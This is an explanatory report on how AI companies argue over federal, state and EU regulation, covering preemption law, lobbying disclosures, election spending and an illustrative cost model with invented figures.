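# Which level of government AI companies want to regulate them, and why their answers change

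## What are AI companies choosing between when they argue over who should regulate them?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence in the United States answer to several governments. Congress can pass laws for the whole country, federal agencies act within the powers Congress gives them, each state passes its own laws, and courts decide whether challenged laws stand. Companies that sell in the European Union must also follow its laws. Since 2023 the leading developers have argued about who should write the rules for AI as well as what the rules should require, and their answers have changed. At various times they have asked for a national regulator, for a federal law that blocks state laws, for states to copy one another's laws, and for an international body.

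Much of the argument concerns "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. State laws and federal drafts mostly define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that follows technology law. Congress has debated many AI bills and enacted little. State legislators have introduced hundreds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. A few of those have become laws that bind the largest developers.

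### Who holds which powers

Congress has the broadest power, because it can regulate interstate commerce and its statutes override state laws that conflict with them. It has not yet used that power to set safety rules for frontier models. A bipartisan group of senators tried to draft such a bill in September 2026, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

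Agencies can do only what a statute lets them do, and no statute gives any of them general authority over AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release, but only under voluntary agreements with companies. CSIS lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the signatories. Where an older statute applies, the executive branch can move fast. On June 12, 2026, the federal government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

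The president can direct federal agencies but cannot write statutes. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". "Patchwork" is also the industry's favorite word for state laws that differ but apply to the same product. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission to explore whether federal rules could displace state ones.

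Lawyers doubted that Trump's executive order would achieve much by itself. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the order lacks the force of law and that state laws will probably stay in effect. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), from another firm, warns of significant obstacles in court. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* says that the FCC regulates communications providers, which AI companies are not. The order also told White House advisers to draft a law for Congress, which suggests that the executive branch could not achieve its aim alone.

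States don't need permission from Washington to regulate AI. They can do so under their police power, a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare, unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it. A state's laws can also have effects well beyond its borders. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a requirement that California places on the model tends to affect the model sold in Ohio too. Trump's order describes some state laws as unlawful on the ground that they regulate commerce beyond the state's borders.

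Courts don't make AI policy, but they decide legal challenges to AI laws, and they do so slowly. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favors free markets, notes that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and that the plaintiff must prove the law unconstitutional. In Colorado, the Justice Department relied on a suit filed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The foundation concludes that the fight belongs in Congress, and its point about how litigation works, at least, is hard to dispute.

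The EU's AI Act is a single regulation for all member states, and it covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. An American developer can comply, build a separate European version, or keep the product out of Europe. The Act also covers more than the American laws do. CSIS found that it has lower size thresholds, lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, and includes societal harms such as large-scale manipulation. Congress cannot displace the Act, so American companies with European customers would have at least two sets of rules to follow even if they got one national rule at home.

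### Preemption, floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides it into two kinds.

Express preemption occurs when the text of a federal statute or regulation specifies which state laws it displaces. For example, the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two House members released in June 2026, would expressly bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

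Implied preemption occurs when a federal law doesn't say that it overrides state law, but judges infer from its structure and purpose that Congress meant it to. For example, if Congress gave a federal agency detailed control over the training and release of every frontier model, a court could decide that this left no room for California's rules, much as the Supreme Court has decided for nuclear safety.

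Judges can also infer preemption from a conflict between two particular rules. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Great American AI Act would allow 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company could obey both by always meeting the shorter deadline. Without an express preemption clause in the federal law, a court would therefore find New York's deadline preempted only if it concluded that Congress had chosen 15 days as the uniform national limit and that a shorter one frustrated its plan.

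Court rulings on that are difficult to predict. The Supreme Court sometimes presumes that Congress did not intend to override the states' police power, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently. Even when a statute has an express preemption clause, judges can find implied preemption beyond its words. Companies that want state laws overridden still have good reason to ask for explicit language, and states have good reason to ask for a savings clause, which lists the state laws a federal statute leaves alone.

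A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed. If the 15-day deadline were a floor, New York could keep its 72 hours.

A ceiling is a federal rule that states may not make stricter. If the 15-day deadline were a ceiling, New York would have to give up its 72-hour deadline.

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, an article on environmental and product risks, argued that federal floors and ceilings differ in who can correct a bad rule. Under a floor, state legislators and state courts stay involved and can correct a weak federal rule. Under a ceiling, one institution decides once for everybody, and nobody else can respond if the decision goes out of date or serves the regulated industry. Buzbee therefore preferred to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice". Defenders of ceilings reply that this finality is the benefit, because a manufacturer can plan around a rule that won't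 change.

AI products change every few months, and the worry that rules will become outdated seems to me too familiar to dismiss, though drafters have tried to address it.

The Great American AI Act's ceiling would expire three years after enactment, and from 2028 the director of CAISI would recommend each year whether to update the key definitions. Three years is still a long time in this field. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another twelve months later.

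A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set time, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. The best-known example, a provision the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

These terms are themselves disputed. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act prefer to say it would "federalize" state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Because the preemption clause lasts for a fixed period, it also meets the definition of a moratorium, although one with federal rules attached.

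### Forum, strictness and exclusivity

AI companies arguing over who should regulate them are making three separate choices about a rule, which are who makes or judges it (the forum), how strict it should be, and whether anybody else may add to it. Descriptions of company positions often obscure these distinctions by sorting the positions into "centralized" (one authority sets the rule for a whole market) and "decentralized" (several authorities each set their own).

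Two proposals from September 2026 both called for strong national regulation of AI but differed on whether states such as California could add their own rules, a difference that labels like "federal regulation" can miss. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes a draft by senators that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. That same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits that would leave states free to go further.

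Moving regulation to a different level of government can also leave its strictness roughly unchanged. The Great American AI Act borrows most of its content from laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Some of its rules are stricter than the state versions. It would require an audit by a licensed outside organization within a year of enactment and every six months after that, while California and New York leave outside audits optional. Other rules, such as the reporting deadline, are looser. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the act's preemption clause a "generational mistake", mainly because it would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling and limit what states could do next.

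The third choice is also a matter of degree. In his order, Trump told the drafters to leave alone state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. The Great American AI Act would displace only state laws aimed at AI development, and would spare general laws, common-law claims and laws on how companies deploy or use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that development and deployment can always be clearly separated. A state law on how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive, but one that forces changes to the chatbot's training or testing before release might not.

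A federal law that blocks state rules and sets none of its own is the hardest case for the usual labels. The House provision of May 2025 came close to this. It covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems, as quoted in Proskauer's *Big Beautiful Bill Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities*, a law firm's summary, and it put no federal safety duties in their place. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, according to the log of the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025).

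That provision was not centralized regulation, because no authority would have set a rule for the market. It makes more sense to describe it by the three choices: Congress would have made the decision for the whole country, imposed no new duties, and barred the states from adding any. AIP's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025* (2025) summarizes a similar House bill from September 2025. The bill combined a temporary moratorium with a requirement for a federal action plan, which is not yet a rule that a company must obey.

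A company's call for "one national standard" reveals little until the company also says what the standard would require and what would happen to state laws in the meantime. The phrase could describe a licensing agency or, more loosely, a ten-year ban on state enforcement.

### The companies

The main developers differ in size, customers and whether they release their model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, while a company with closed weights runs the model on computers it controls.

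- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, sells to a mass consumer audience as well as to businesses, and keeps the weights of its strongest models closed.
- Anthropic makes Claude, earns most of its revenue from businesses and software developers, and keeps its weights closed.
- Google, which lives mainly on advertising, builds its closed Gemini models into search, phones and cloud services, and releases the weights of a smaller family called Gemma.
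- Microsoft sells AI mostly to other companies, through its cloud and office software, and relies heavily on OpenAI's models.
- Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns its money from advertising, and spent years releasing the weights of its Llama models.
- xAI makes the Grok chatbot, has close ties to the social network X, and has released the weights of some older models. It is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.
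- Andreessen Horowitz, the most prominent of the allied investors, is a venture capital firm with stakes in many start-ups, some of which build on open models from other companies.

These differences affect how hard a rule is to follow. A duty to be able to shut down every copy of a model is manageable for a company with closed weights, but close to impossible for one whose model other people have downloaded to their own computers. Which rules apply can also depend on a company's size. The heaviest duties in the Great American AI Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which leaves out most start-ups. The Senate draft would have covered only the most advanced models, and Reuters named only three American companies that had them: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

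### The main measures

The table lists the measures that come up most often in the companies' lobbying, in rough order of date.

| Measure | Forum | Date and status | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | State | Signed May 2024; xAI later sued | Targets discrimination by AI systems | Washington Legal Foundation; Federal Register |
| EU AI Act | EU | Enacted June 2024 | Sets safety and transparency duties for models sold in the EU | CSIS |
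| California SB 1047 | State | Vetoed September 2024 | Would have put duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required a shutdown capability | CSIS |
| Federal moratorium | Congress | House passed it May 22, 2025; Senate struck it July 1, 2025 | Would have barred enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years | Proskauer; Senate Daily Press Gallery |
| California SB 53 | State | Signed September 2025 | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports | CSIS |
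| Executive Order 14365 | President | Signed December 11, 2025 | Orders lawsuits and funding limits against states with "onerous" AI laws | Federal Register |
| New York RAISE Act | State | Passed June 2025; signed December 2025 | Resembles SB 53, with a 72-hour reporting deadline | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | State | Passed by June 2026, when it awaited signature | Adds mandatory outside audits | Future of Privacy Forum |
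| Massachusetts S. 2630 | State | Still a proposal in June 2026 | Resembles SB 53; outside audits optional | CSIS |
| Great American AI Act | Congress | Discussion draft, June 4, 2026 | Would set federal frontier rules and block state laws on model development for three years | Roll Call |

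## What do lobbying filings, public comments and testimony reveal, and what do they hide?

Companies seldom say in one document which level of government should regulate them, how strictly, and whether it should be the only one to do so. Quarterly federal lobbying reports show who lobbied, on which subjects and at what cost, but companies don't have to state their position in them. Comments to agencies, testimony and letters contain arguments, but companies produce them only on particular occasions, which they often choose.

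### The federal lobbying report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that employ lobbyists to file a quarterly report with Congress, known as the LD-2. In it, a company estimates its lobbying spending, describes the issues it lobbied on, and names its lobbyists and the government bodies they contacted. It doesn't have to say whether it supported or opposed a bill, which clause it cared about, which lawmakers it met, or how much it spent on each issue.

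Some filers volunteer their position on legislation. In a report for the last quarter of 2025 that Congress.wiki republished, one organization wrote that it had "Lobbied in support of" bills to rein in big technology companies. AI developers could also state their positions in their filings.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers April to June 2026, shows what a fairly detailed LD-2 looks like.

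- Lines 1 to 11 identify the filer and the period. Anthony Cimino, who is also one of the company's lobbyists, signed the report on July 20.
- Lines 12 and 13 are for money. Lobbying firms report income from a client, and companies with their own lobbyists report expenses, as a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic reported $1.97 million, its highest quarterly figure up to then, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by a group that campaigns against money in politics.
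- Line 14 gives the accounting method. Method A counts only lobbying as the Act defines it, which means federal lobbying. Method C uses the tax code's definition, which also takes in state lobbying and appeals to the public. Two companies with identical activities could therefore report different totals. Anthropic (2026) used Method A in its report for the previous quarter.
- Line 15 is a code for the general subject, with a separate page for each code. Anthropic used seven: computers, science, defense, health, consumer safety, energy and labor.
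- Line 16 lists specific issues, and is the part that researchers mostly want. On the computer page Anthropic listed 25 items: nine broad topics, one federal rule on chip exports, and 15 bills or budgets. They range from military AI and children's online safety to job losses and "distillation", which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic then repeated all 25 on the science page, so the report looks longer than it is.
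- Line 17 lists the bodies contacted. For computers, science and defense, Anthropic listed both houses of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. For health, energy and child safety it listed Congress alone. "U.S. Senate" could mean one office or a hundred.
- Line 18 names the lobbyists, seven in all. It also has a column for former government jobs, which Anthropic left blank this time because it had already reported them. The previous quarter's report shows that one lobbyist had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and that another had worked for a member of the House until January 2026.
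- Lines 19 to 29 cover foreign interests, changes of address, affiliated organizations and lobbyists' criminal convictions.

### What the reports can show about preemption

Anthropic did not use the word "preemption" in that report. It also did not list the Great American AI Act, which House members had released in draft in June, during the same quarter. The draft had no bill number yet, but that can't fully explain the omission, because Anthropic listed the AI National Security Safeguards Act without one.

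Anthropic may still have lobbied on preemption. One of the broad topics it listed, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could cover any conversation about state laws. Preemption clauses also appear in bills on other subjects. Republicans put the 2025 moratorium in a tax and spending bill, so a line about the annual defense bill or a child-safety bill might involve preemption. The report shows that Anthropic paid people to discuss AI legislation with Congress, the White House and two departments, but not whether they discussed preemption or what they asked for.

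OpenAI's filings disclose even less. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in expenses and describes the company's work under the issue code for computers as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". It names no bill. During that quarter, Trump signed the order against state AI laws and OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the White House, but the report doesn't show whether they discussed the order or supported it.

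A filing is most useful when a company names a bill with only a few AI provisions. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2025 mentioned AI provisions in the tax and spending bill, according to Axios (2025). The best-known of these was the ten-year moratorium, so Anthropic very probably lobbied on it. Only its executives' public statements show that the company opposed the moratorium.

Advocates sometimes claim more than this evidence allows. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group critical of the industry, says Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the companies pushing for "blanket AI preemption". That may be right about some of them, but an LD-2 lobbying report could neither confirm nor refute it. A company that would accept preemption only alongside strong federal rules is not seeking blanket preemption.

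### Records in which companies take a side

The Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of a lobbying contact excludes testimony to a congressional committee and written comments that a company files in a public proceeding. The exclusion makes sense because both are already public, but it means that the clearest statements of a company's position may not appear in its LD-2 report.

Comments go into a docket, a public file that a federal agency opens when it wants outside views on a rule or plan. A company's comment is signed and dated, and usually gives reasons. Several developers used comments to the White House in 2025 to argue about state laws. But the agency chooses the questions and a company can ignore any of them, so silence in a comment is hard to interpret. Comments also take little effort, so a company may ask for something in one that it would never spend money or political favors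 to get.

The advantage of testimony is that lawmakers can ask follow-up questions. Witnesses aren't always under oath, but deliberately misleading a congressional inquiry is a crime either way. However, hearings encourage vague agreement, such as a call for one national standard. Lawmakers can send written questions afterward, and the replies are often more precise than anything the witness said at the hearing.

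After a state legislature passes a bill, companies write to the governor to ask for a signature or a veto. These letters are better evidence of a company's side because each concerns a single finished bill. But a company that spent months weakening a bill can endorse what remains, and anyone who reads only the letter would think the company had supported the bill from the beginning.

State lobbying registers can fill in those earlier months, but their rules differ. Massachusetts and Colorado require lobbyists to give their position on each bill, which is more than Congress requires, while California requires companies to list the bills they lobbied on but not their side. Fortune (2026) points out that federal totals leave out the time and money that large technology companies spend on state and local politics. That is a large omission in a dispute about state laws. One person quoted by Bloomberg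 Government described clients as engaging at the federal level while "playing Whac-a-Mole at the state level". The state lobbying is recorded in up to fifty separate registers, each with its own format.

Trade associations make all of these records harder to interpret. An association lobbies in its own name with its members' money, and a member can endorse a bill that the association opposes without either having to explain the difference. Issue One counted $440,000 of federal lobbying by TechNet in the second quarter of 2026, and $60,000 by NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta. Those sums are small next to what the members spend themselves, but they don't include the associations' work against state bills. An association's opposition is weak evidence of any one member's position, but it is a reason to ask a company that has endorsed a bill whether its association is lobbying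 against it.

### What the companies spend

Anthropic's reported quarterly spending on federal lobbying rose about twentyfold in just over two years, from $100,000 in early 2024, according to Legilist, a database of lobbying records. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly, reaching $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog group.

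Meta still spends several times as much as either. Axios (2025) reported that it spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025, and *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) ranked it first again that autumn. Its total for the year was $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a newsletter article that relays Bloomberg's figures. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026. By then, AI developers were also lobbying about antitrust law, from which Anthropic wanted a narrow waiver.

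The table gives federal lobbying expenses in millions of dollars. A dash means that the sources in that row give no separate figure.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 | – | – | 8.0 | Axios |
| Q2 2025 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 3.2 | – | 5.8 | Axios; Legilist |
| Q3 2025 | 1.01 | – | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.8 | Axios; Legilist |
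| Q4 2025 | 0.84 | 0.89 | – | – | about 6.7, by subtraction | Legilist; OpenAI; *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| All of 2025 | 3.13 | – | 13.10 (Alphabet) | 9.36 | 26.29 | Legilist; *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| Q1 2026 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 2.9 | – | 7.1 | Axios; Revolving Door Project |
| Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.2 | 3.57 | 2.69 | 5.99 | Axios; Issue One |
| Q3 2026 | 7.5 with OpenAI and Nvidia | see Anthropic | – | – | 5.9 | POGO; Gold |

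OpenAI's nonprofit parent reported another $150,000 in lobbying spending in a separate filing for the second quarter of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz reported $650,000 and $790,000 in the first two quarters of that year, partly for lobbying on cryptocurrency. X, the social network tied to xAI, reported $190,000 in the second quarter of 2026. SpaceX now owns xAI, so any AI lobbying by SpaceX would be part of a total that also covers rockets and satellites.

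Nick Schwellenbach's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. POGO connects the rise to criticism of AI from both parties and to the prospect of more regulation.

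POGO's figures don't match the table exactly. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total only $4.4 million. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) similarly gives Anthropic $1.1 million for the last quarter of 2025, against $840,000 in the company's own report. A likely cause is double counting. Outside lobbying firms file their own reports, but a company's total should already include what it pays them, so adding the two counts some money twice. Figures also depend on which corporate entity is counted. Axios gives Google $3.57 million for the second quarter of 2026, while Issue One gives its parent, Alphabet, $5.3 million.

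Counts for the whole industry are even less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI work in the last quarter of 2025. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, cited a later Bloomberg Government analysis that put the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the reported record, so the two analyses must have counted differently.

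These sums are a poor measure of how much a company cares about who regulates AI. Meta's lobbying in early 2026 also covered privacy, encryption and moving data across borders, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Nearly everything Anthropic lobbies on concerns AI, so the growth in its spending is more informative. However, that spending jumped in the same quarter as its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and it listed procurement and "acceptable use policy" among its issues. The figures support the claim that AI developers have become serious lobbyists in Washington, but they don't show how much of the money went to arguments about state law.

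### Election money

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals to spend on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but some nonprofits that pay for political advertising don't have to. Critics call these nonprofits' spending "dark money".

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to both kinds of group for the 2026 midterms by late September. The center, which favors tighter campaign finance law, compares this with the cryptocurrency industry's earlier spending against regulation. Its total combines donors with opposing aims. Anthropic's donations contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action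 and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Leading the Future is the largest group that wants lighter AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch it in August 2025. It backs candidates from both parties who favor a single national approach to AI and opposes candidates who promote strict state laws. A donation from an OpenAI executive is not a donation from the company, although people often call the group OpenAI's super PAC.

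Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards, in two equal donations, the second in late July 2026. The figure comes from Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post report written with evident suspicion of the company. When Anthropic announced its first donation, it said the group would oppose preempting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger protections, a form of conditional preemption.

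Meta has concentrated on the states. It pledged tens of millions of dollars to two super PACs, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Issue One (2025). Both support candidates for state office who are friendly to the AI industry. This suggests that Meta doesn't expect Congress to settle AI regulation soon, since it would then have less reason to spend so heavily on state candidates.

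The two sides met in a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran against Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Bores, as part of a $10 million effort by groups tied to Anthropic. Leading the Future paid for attacks on Bores, who lost. Primary voters have many reasons for their choice, so the result is weak evidence of what they think about state AI laws. It may still matter to other state legislators who are considering a similar bill and hope to run for Congress.

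Elsewhere, Public First Action had spent little by September. Earle mentions about $100,000 for an ad praising Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois congresswoman who supports government oversight of AI.

Companies also use more conventional political action committees. Anthropic formed one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. It can donate directly to candidates from both parties and relies on voluntary employee contributions, which federal law caps at $5,000 per person a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

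State election filings can reveal a sponsor whom voters might not otherwise notice. A California filing lists OpenAI (2026) as a sponsor of the committee of the "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition", whose name suggests a group of families. The filing also traces OpenAI's operating company to a parent whose members include Microsoft.

### Coding a statement

To compare positions over time, researchers have to sort sentences into categories, or "code" them. Many published counts code only the topic. For example, *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady for the consumer group Public Citizen, used 2025 disclosures to count lobbyists who worked on AI. The total was more than 3,500, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. A lobbyist who reported AI work once counts the same as one who did nothing else, and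 the count doesn't distinguish supporters of regulation from opponents.

A simple scheme for positions needs three entries per statement.

| Entry | What the coder records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Who the company wants to make or judge the rule | Congress, federal agency, state, court, EU, international body, not stated |
| Strictness | The heaviest duty the company accepts | 0: no new duty; 1: publishing or reporting; 2: outside audits or tests; 3: government power to block a release; not stated |
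| Condition | When the company would let that rule displace others | Always, only if the rule meets a stated standard, never, not stated |

The measures in the first section help define the strictness scale. The 2025 House moratorium scores 0, California's SB 53 scores 1, Illinois's SB 315 scores 2 because it requires outside audits, and the Senate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models scores 3.

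Bloomberg Government reported that major AI companies "favor a federal standard over state-by-state regulation". The forum they prefer seems to be Congress, since the article adds that Congress would need to act for such a policy to last. Another coder might enter "not stated", because a federal agency could also set a standard. The strictness of the standard they want is coded as "not stated".

Two careful coders would be most likely to disagree about condition. One would read "over" as "in place of" and conclude that the companies always want state laws displaced. The other would read it as a preference about who should act first, which leaves open whether states may add to the federal rule. Both readings are reasonable, but the first coder has found a group of companies that want unconditional preemption, while the second has found nothing about preemption.

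The sentence is a problem partly because it is a reporter's summary of several companies at once, so coders should work from each company's own words wherever they exist. They should also work separately, ideally with the company's name hidden, publish how often they agreed, and enter "not stated" freely. For example, Anthropic's lobbying entry on "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" would be coded "not stated" for both strictness and condition.

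It also helps to record the date, the audience and the question the company was answering. A company that praises a state bill in a letter to a governor in September and asks Congress for a national standard in March may have changed its mind, or may have held both views all along and been asked about them at different times.

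## When does a company gain from one national rule instead of many state rules?

AI companies usually argue that a single national rule would cost them less, because obeying many different state laws takes more lawyers and engineers than obeying one federal law. The cost model below uses invented figures to illustrate this argument and to separate two reasons for wanting a federal law that companies tend to treat as one.

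### A cost model with invented numbers

Imagine a company that sells one product in every state and can't afford to make a different version for each. Every law has a strictness score, starting at 0 for a law that demands nothing. (This scale has no upper limit, unlike the 0-to-3 scale for coding statements above.) State laws then cost the company money in two ways:

- It pays an amount, c, for each point of strictness. Only the strictest state matters here, because a product that satisfies that state satisfies the others too.
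- It pays a smaller amount, d, for each additional state law that isn't identical to one it already follows. This covers separate forms, deadlines and legal advice.

Under a federal ceiling the company follows one law and pays c times the strictness of that law.

Suppose that c is $10 million, d is $2 million, and three states have passed laws with strictness 2, 3 and 4. The strictest law costs the company $40 million and the other two add $2 million each, for a total of $44 million. A federal ceiling would cost the company less than that at any strictness below 4.4. The company would therefore gain even from a federal law slightly stricter than any state's, because dealing with one law instead of three saves it $4 million.

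Lower strictness can save a company much more than uniformity. If Congress set the ceiling at 4, the company would save only that $4 million. If Congress set it at 2, the company would save $24 million, $20 million of it from the lower strictness. A company that objects only to the differences between state laws should accept a ceiling as strict as the strictest state law, so a company that asks for a much lower one also wants weaker regulation.

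Companies also worry about laws that states haven't passed yet. If a fourth state passed a law at strictness 6, the company's cost would rise to $66 million: $60 million for the new strictest law and $2 million for each of the other three. If the company thinks there is an even chance of that, its expected cost under state laws is $55 million, and a federal ceiling below 5.5 would cost less. The company might later regret accepting the ceiling. At a ceiling of 5 it would pay $50 million, which is $6 million more than the three state laws would have cost if the fourth never passed.

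When states pass matching laws, a company no longer pays for the differences between them, but it still pays for their strictness. If all three states had the same law at strictness 4, the company would pay $40 million, and a federal ceiling would help only if it were weaker than that shared law. If there is still an even chance that a fourth state passes its own law at strictness 6, the expected cost is $51 million, only $4 million less than without the matching laws.

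| State laws | Calculation ($ million) | Cost to the company | A federal ceiling is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different laws at 2, 3 and 4 | 40 + 2 + 2 | $44 million | 4.4 |
| The same, plus a fourth law at 6 | 60 + 2 + 2 + 2 | $66 million | 6.6 |
| An even chance of the fourth law | (44 + 66) ÷ 2 | $55 million | 5.5 |
| Three identical laws at 4 | 40 | $40 million | 4.0 |
| Three identical laws at 4, even chance of a fourth at 6 | (40 + 62) ÷ 2 | $51 million | 5.1 |
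| State laws blocked, no federal rule | 0 | $0 | Never |

The results depend on the ratio of d to c, which differs between companies. A start-up with a small product might pay only $1 million per point of strictness but the same $2 million for each extra law, since lawyers don't charge start-ups much less. Three state laws with strictness 2, 3 and 4 would then cost it $8 million, and it would gain from any federal ceiling below 8. This supports the claim, popular with venture investors, that a patchwork hurts small companies most. But the claim holds only for laws that apply to small companies, and the heaviest duties in frontier AI laws mostly don't.

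A federal floor never lowers the company's compliance costs in this model. If Congress set a floor at 3, the company would still have to meet the state law at 4, and might also have to fill in a federal form. A company could still support a floor because it would burden competitors more, a motive economists call raising rivals' costs.

In the model, a moratorium with no federal rule is always the cheapest option for a company, whatever the values of c and d. It costs the company nothing, while even a very weak federal ceiling, at strictness 1, costs $10 million. A company that opposes a moratorium, as Anthropic did in 2025, must therefore value something that the model omits.

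A company might prefer a national ceiling to a moratorium because it fears a stricter law later. Suppose that a ceiling at strictness 3 would last and cost the company $30 million, while a moratorium would cost nothing unless a disaster led Congress to pass a panicked law at strictness 10, which would cost $100 million. The moratorium has the higher expected cost if the chance of such a law exceeds 30%. The company might also want a regulator's approval to reassure its customers, or its leaders might believe that the product needs regulating.

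A single bill can set a ceiling on some subjects and act as a moratorium on others. In June 2026 a coalition of state lawmakers wrote that the Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of any model "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections", according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The act contains rules for frontier developers, so the complaint is too broad as worded. It is stronger for the other laws the coalition mentioned, such as those on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse content. Where the act blocks a state law without replacing it, the last row of the table describes developers' situation.

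### Why companies turn to Washington after states act

In 1985, long before today's AI companies existed, the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that inconsistent state laws could lead an industry to lobby for uniform federal regulation. They thought good intentions in Congress did not fully explain federal environmental statutes. For example, they attributed the first major federal air pollution laws partly to carmakers and soft coal producers who faced increasingly strict and varied state laws.

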